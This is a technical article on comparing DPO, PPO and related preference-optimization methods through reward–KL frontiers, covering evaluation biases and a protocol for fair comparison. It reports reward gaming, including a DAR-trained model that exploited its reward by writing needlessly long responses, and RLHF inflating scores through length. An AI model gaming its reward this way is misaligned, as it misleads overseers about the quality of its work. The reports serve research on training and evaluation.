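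Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO and with an offline version of REBEL, which fits the difference between two rewards. Each method had 225 training runs with different models, data and settings. The chat scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the coding score is the share of LeetCode tests passed:

| Model and task | DPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air chat | 47.7% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
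| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback chat | 39.4% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air chat | 42.1% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback chat | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama 8B, coding | 30.2% | 26.1% | 32.7% |

No method sampled new responses during training, so online sampling can't explain QRPO's lead. More detailed rewards don't clearly explain it either. REBEL uses the size of the reward difference, which DPO ignores, but did no better than DPO overall. On Magpie-Air, QRPO estimated each quantile from a single reference response, so q was either 0 or 1, depending only on whether the training response scored at least as high as that reference response.

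The comparison also doesn't explain why a separate reward model might help when both methods use the same data. The chat rewards and the labels for most of DPO's pairs came from ArmoRM, an existing reward model trained on other data. Matrenok and colleagues left online data and a comparison with methods such as GRPO to future work, so their results don't show how much online sampling would add to the same reward signal.

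The QRPO paper doesn't report the KL its trained policies reached. The loss implies a target KL, because for small β the ideal policy for q has a KL of about log(1/β) − 1. The β values for chat, from 0.0003 to 0.003, correspond to targets between 7.1 and 4.8 nats. The trained policies may have ended at different KLs, and DPO's β doesn't imply a comparable target, so QRPO may have won partly by moving further from the reference.

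### A higher frontier or another point on it?

If a reward model's scores are exactly twice the true rewards, the effect is the same as halving β. The ideal policy is further from the reference but still on the ideal frontier. If the reward model instead scores long summaries too highly, some of the policy's KL comes from writing longer summaries, and the policy falls below the frontier.

The generation–verification account and the result for scarce comparisons both predict a higher frontier for RLHF than for DPO, provided the simpler reward is more accurate about which responses are better, not just about the scale of the scores. Tang and colleagues found that online training did better than offline training at equal KL, which fits this prediction, but training on fresh responses could also explain the advantage.

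RLHF should also have the better frontier when the policy network is limited. With the true reward and exact optimization, RLHF finds the best policy the network can represent for the shared objective at every β, so DPO with the same network cannot beat it on that objective. When the reward model is weak and the policy network is adequate, DPO is predicted to do better, with its policies on the ideal frontier.

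Weaker regularization should only move the policy to a different point on the same reward–KL frontier, unless the extra movement favors bad responses that the data don't cover. The same is true of extra rounds of training with an updated reference. Matrenok and colleagues show that, for a fixed reward, N rounds at a given β have the same ideal policy as one round at β/N. The second round of online DPO in the summarization experiments could therefore have raised the win rate by moving the policy further along the same frontier.

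## What can make one method's frontier look better than it is?

Experimenters choose how to score responses, how to estimate KL and which policies to plot. Each choice affects where the DPO and PPO frontiers lie, and any of them can reverse the order of the two curves without any change to the trained policies.

### Who scores the responses

PPO trains on a proxy reward model and DPO doesn't, so a plot of proxy reward tends to favor PPO. Suppose the gold reward and the proxy's error are independent, and each is normally distributed over the reference policy's responses with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy's score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2. At a KL divergence of 4.5 nats from the reference, the policy with the highest expected proxy reward gains √2 × √(2 × 4.5), or 4.24 points of proxy reward. Half of that comes from the error, so the gain in gold reward is 2.12.

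Suppose a DPO policy at the same KL has learned an equally accurate reward, with errors unrelated to the proxy's. Its gold gain is also 2.12, but its proxy gain is only 2.12, because DPO's errors don't raise the proxy score. PPO's point is twice as high on the proxy score, although the policies are equally good. With real data the bias would probably be smaller, since two models that learn from the same pairs share some of their errors.

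An AI judge causes the same problem if its preferences resemble the training labels. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on GPT-4's preferences and varied PPO's KL penalty. The weakest penalty gave the highest win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which GPT-4 judges, while accuracy on GSM8K's school math problems fell. In a separate three-epoch run, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate kept improving, but scores peaked after one epoch on GSM8K and after half an epoch on a test of following precise instructions. *RLHF roundup*, an Interconnects newsletter post about these models, describes them as "extremely yappy and a little unhinged" despite their high AlpacaEval scores.

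Random errors by a judge are less harmful. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, estimated that their judge was right 70% of the time. If its errors were random, a true win rate of 60% would appear as 54% (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), so the better method's lead would shrink but not reverse.

Even when a program can check answers, the score can depend on how strictly it treats their format. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) tested a three-billion-parameter model on GSM8K before any further training. The model scored 62.9% when the program accepted answers in a flexible format and 10.7% when it required an exact one. A method could therefore raise the strict score a lot just by teaching the format.

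### Which policies go on the plot

Suppose a DPO run reaches a 62% win rate at a KL of 10 nats and finishes with 50% at 40 nats, while a PPO run finishes with 60% at 12 nats. PPO dominates DPO if the experimenter plots only the final models, but DPO's earlier checkpoint dominates PPO's final model.

Plotting every checkpoint has its own bias, because the upper edge of a cloud of points favors lucky measurements. A win rate near 50% on 256 prompts has a standard error of 3.1 points. If 40 equally good policies have independent errors, the best measurement is on average 2.16 standard errors too high. With four policies, it is 1.03 too high. The method with 40 checkpoints would lead by about 3.5 points through selection alone. (In Google DeepMind's comparison of online and offline training, the offline method had the larger pool of runs and still lost.)

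Choosing checkpoints on one set of prompts and scoring them on another removes this bias. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) did this for both DPO and PPO, selecting settings and checkpoints by win rate on held-out training-style prompts, without looking at the AlpacaEval test scores. It reported averages over three seeds.

### How much tuning each method received

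Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, showed how much a weak PPO baseline can distort a comparison. They trained the 34-billion-parameter model Code Llama on APPS, a collection of programming problems, and added three changes to PPO one at a time. Advantage normalization rescales the advantages in each batch. The second change was a larger batch, and the third let the reference slowly follow the policy as a moving average. Iterative DPO trained on pairs of programs, mostly the model's own samples, which the test cases had labeled as correct or incorrect. The percentages are problems solved within five attempts:

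| Policy | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO, batch of 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalization | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + larger batch | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Iterative DPO would have come out well ahead if the experiment had used the first version of PPO, but the last version of PPO wins at every level of difficulty. On dialogue, the same changes raised PPO's reward only from 0.706 to 0.718, and both figures were above DPO's 0.611.

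Giving every method a grid of the same size doesn't guarantee equal tuning. Spangher and colleagues tried three values of each of three settings for every algorithm, but many of the best runs used the lowest learning rate in the grid, so an even lower one might have been better. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2025) found that DPO, length-normalized DPO and SimPO performed similarly at their best settings but differed greatly at other settings. A narrow sweep can therefore favor whichever method is least sensitive to its settings.

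### Noise in the KL estimate

If the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 12 nats across responses, a KL estimate from 256 responses has a standard error of 12/√256, or 0.75 nats, and a 95% margin of about 1.5 nats. Where the frontier rises by 0.1 of reward per nat, a KL error of 1.5 nats looks like a reward difference of 0.15. Drawing the frontier along the upper edge of the points makes this worse, because policies whose KL was underestimated are more likely to be on that edge.

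More samples make the KL estimate less noisy, and Lambert points out that some estimators have lower variance. One option is to take the sequential KL that Zeng and colleagues tracked, with the policy's distribution as the first argument, and average it over the policy's own responses. This is usually less noisy than averaging log-ratios.

### Response length

Sequence KL is summed over tokens, so a policy can move right on the plot just by writing longer responses. Suppose policy A writes 80 tokens with a KL of 8 nats, and policy B writes 200 tokens with a KL of 14 nats. B has a higher KL per response but a lower KL per token (0.07 nats against 0.10). If B also has the higher reward, it dominates A on a per-token plot, but neither policy dominates on a sequence KL plot.

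Length can affect the vertical axis too. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that RLHF relies to a surprising extent on making responses longer. Adjusting scores for length corrects only the vertical axis, whereas a length penalty during training, such as the one in the DPO experiments on over-optimization, changes the policy.

A limit on response length leaves some of the KL unmeasured. If the limit is 256 tokens and a policy would have written 400, the KL from the last 144 isn't counted. The limit can also favor PPO. Ivison and colleagues gave PPO a large negative reward, such as −10, for any response that reached the limit, but DPO received no such signal.

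### Sampling temperature

As with the DPO paper's summaries, changing the sampling temperature changes the KL. Suppose that only two tokens are possible at each of 50 positions. The reference gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the trained policy 80% and 20%. The estimate then depends on the temperature for sampling and on the temperature for calculating log-probabilities:

| Sampling temperature | Policy's log-probabilities at | Reference's log-probabilities at | Estimate (nats) |
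|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 9.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 8.4 |

The last estimate takes its samples from one policy and its log-probabilities from another, so it isn't a KL divergence. This mistake is easy to make because a model outputs log-probabilities at temperature 1 by default.

The sampling settings for PPO's training responses also vary. Ivison and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, while Xu and colleagues used a temperature of 1 but allowed only the 200 most probable tokens at each position. A plot made at temperature 1 with all tokens allowed would show somewhat different policies from those that generated the training responses.

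### A different reference on the horizontal axis

The mixed KL that *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* plots for its online method, DAR, can greatly understate the distance from the starting model. DAR maximizes the advantage A minus two KL penalties:

E[A(x, y)] − β(α KL(π‖π₀) + (1 − α) KL(π‖π_t))

Here π₀ is the starting model and π_t is the policy that generated the current batch. In the frontier plots α is 0.1, and DAR's horizontal position is an interpolated KL with the same weights. If a DAR policy is 20 nats from the starting model and 0.5 nats from π_t, its interpolated KL is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 2.45 nats. The plots compare this with the ordinary KL of methods such as GRPO, so a GRPO policy equally far from the starting model would appear at 20 nats.

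The paper argues that divergence from a fixed starting model is the wrong quantity to limit. As training moves π_t away from π₀, fewer and fewer policies satisfy both PPO's clipping, which is relative to π_t, and its KL penalty, which is relative to π₀. If the starting model rarely writes a certain kind of excellent response, the fixed penalty strongly discourages the policy from producing it, however reliable the evidence that the response is good. DAR's two penalties are equivalent to one penalty against a reference proportional to π₀^α π_t^(1−α), which shifts as the policy improves.

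Its experiments give this some support. On helpfulness prompts, PPO beat the starting model in 80.9% of comparisons, and a version with both penalties and the usual clipping beat it in 90.4%. That version used α = 0.9, so even an interpolated KL would have shortened its distance from π₀ by only about a tenth. This makes its better frontier more convincing than DAR's. However, the search for PPO covered only five values of β, while the search for the new version covered five values of β and five of α. The final learning rates and the number of passes over each batch also differed.

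The same paper gives a reason to keep some fixed anchor. As α fell, rewards rose and responses grew longer. At α = 0, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the DAR-trained model exploited the reward by writing needlessly long responses, and 8% of them never ended properly.

A fixed reference also limits the total distance from the starting model, which matters for forgetting as well as reward. Lambert cites a finding from *RL's Razor* that the KL from the starting model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much of its earlier skills a model forgot. This finding used forward KL, so it is better evidence for measuring from a fixed starting model than for using the particular divergence on a reward–KL plot.

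The argument for a moving reference concerns training, so the frontier's KL axis can still measure distance from the starting model. DAR already weights each training response by (π₀/π_t)^α. For responses sampled at temperature 1, the average negative logarithm of this weight, divided by α, is exactly KL(π_t‖π₀). DAR could therefore report its distance from the starting model with almost no extra computation.

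### Training with no KL penalty

Some recent recipes have no KL penalty, and those for Kimi K2 to K3 don't even keep a reference policy, according to Lambert. In TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version had none. Developers of such agents worry more about the gap between the policy being updated and the slightly different one that generated the samples.

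Removing the penalty can also be fairly harmless with a learned reward. On dialogue, Xu and colleagues' PPO had a reward of 0.705 with β = 0, 0.718 with β = 0.1 and 0.629 with β = 0.2. They kept the checkpoint with the best validation score, which may have partly substituted for the penalty.

A policy trained without a KL penalty still has a measurable KL from its reference model. Lambert shows a GRPO run with β = 0 in which this KL rose and then fluctuated over about a million training responses. Checkpoints from such a run can go on a frontier plot if the starting model is still available.

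### PPO's wins without a KL axis

The best-known comparisons after the original DPO paper favor PPO, but they report scores without KL. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and scored responses with a reward model that neither method had used in training. DPO scored 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. Human evaluators preferred PPO to DPO in 45% of comparisons, preferred DPO in 29%, and rated the rest as ties.

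PPO's largest lead was on programming. On CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten. PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, the SFT model 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and DPO none. PPO received the test results directly as rewards, so the comparison didn't test learning from human preferences. DPO's output included a lot of meaningless code, a sign that training had failed. The policy may have moved extremely far from the reference, and a larger β or an earlier checkpoint might have prevented this.

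PPO's nominal β of 0.1 doesn't indicate its distance either, because the reference moved during training. PPO's advantage also depended on scale. With the 7B Code Llama, PPO was slightly worse than the SFT model on APPS at every difficulty level, though still better than iterative DPO.

Ivison and colleagues made a more even comparison. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, with DPO and PPO on the same labeled pairs from five datasets. The overall score averages six categories of benchmarks:

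| Preference data | DPO: overall | PPO: overall | DPO: coding | PPO: coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 56.8 | 56.8 | 45.1 | 45.1 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 | 46.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| Helpful and Harmless | 57.8 | 57.9 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. It was 2.9 points better on coding but 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. DPO scored below the SFT model on coding with three of the datasets, while PPO never did. PPO may have found better policies, or it may have preserved coding ability by staying closer to the SFT model. These explanations imply different KLs, but the paper doesn't report them. They can't be inferred from the penalties either, since β was 0.01 for DPO and 0.05 for PPO.

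Larger and newer comparisons have the same gap. Spangher and colleagues ran more than 3,500 training runs of 17 algorithms with two-billion-parameter models. PPO was not among the top algorithms, which were DPO, IPO, GRPO, best-of-N cloning and REINFORCE (a simpler relative of PPO). But their DPO collected new preferences during training, so the study doesn't test offline DPO. They also chose the best runs by reward and overlap with reference summaries, without matching KL.

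Li compared eight methods in about 240 runs, using models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K and DPO scored 49.1%, but on harder mathematics problems they scored 26.6% and 26.5%. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty and DPO's β was 0.1, so the difference on GSM8K could reflect how far each model moved from its reference model as well as the method used.

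### Why a higher score isn't a higher frontier

A score reported without a KL gives a policy's vertical position on the reward–KL plot but not its horizontal position. On UltraFeedback, PPO gained 5.4 points over the SFT model and DPO gained 4.2. If both methods were on the same frontier and gains grew with the square root of KL, PPO's larger gain would require (5.4/4.2)², or 1.65, times as much KL. In that case, stopping DPO at 10 nats and PPO at 16.5 would explain the whole difference in their gains.

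The score difference could equally understate PPO's advantage. It would if PPO had stopped at 8 nats, because PPO's policy would then dominate DPO's. A developer who only wants the highest score can still use these results, as long as both methods were tuned for that score.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. **Start from the same model and labels.** Use one SFT model as the fixed reference and one set of preference pairs. A large gold model should label the pairs and score the final policies, but PPO should train on a separate proxy fitted to those pairs. Run offline DPO, online DPO with the proxy, PPO with the proxy and PPO with the gold reward. Online DPO helps to separate the effect of fresh responses from that of the loss, and the last run reveals how much of PPO's shortfall comes from optimization.

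2. **Tune each method until its best settings are inside the search range.** Include learning rate, batch size and training length, and for PPO also advantage normalization and the value function. Report results for an equal number of runs and for equal compute. These can differ a lot, since Ivison and colleagues needed about three days for a PPO run, plus ten hours for the reward model, and nine hours for DPO.

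3. **Cover the same range of KL.** Vary β separately for each method until its checkpoints extend from about 1 to 32 nats. Equal values of β are no help here, as Tang and colleagues found for offline losses. Save a checkpoint whenever the KL passes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 nats. Use at least three seeds and check that they produce different models. Li discovered that a software fault had made three supposedly independent DPO runs identical, all with a score of 51.18%.

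4. **Measure KL from the original SFT model.** Sample at temperature 1 with every token allowed, and sum the log-ratios over the whole response, including the end marker. Use the same generous length limit for every policy. If the log-ratio's standard deviation is 12 nats, 1,000 responses give a standard error of 0.38 nats. Report average length and the share of unfinished responses.

5. **Select and score on different prompts.** For each method and KL level, choose the best settings on validation prompts, then measure gold reward on test prompts. Add a second test set from another source, as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* did with 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Have people compare a sample of DPO and PPO responses at the same KL, since the gold model is itself only a stand-in for human judgement.

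6. **Report differences at fixed KLs.** Give the DPO–PPO gap in gold reward at 2, 4, 8 and 16 nats, with intervals that account for variation between seeds and prompts as well as error in the KL. Leave out any level that only one method reached. Report each method's peak reward and the KL at which it occurs separately, and plot proxy reward on its own graph.
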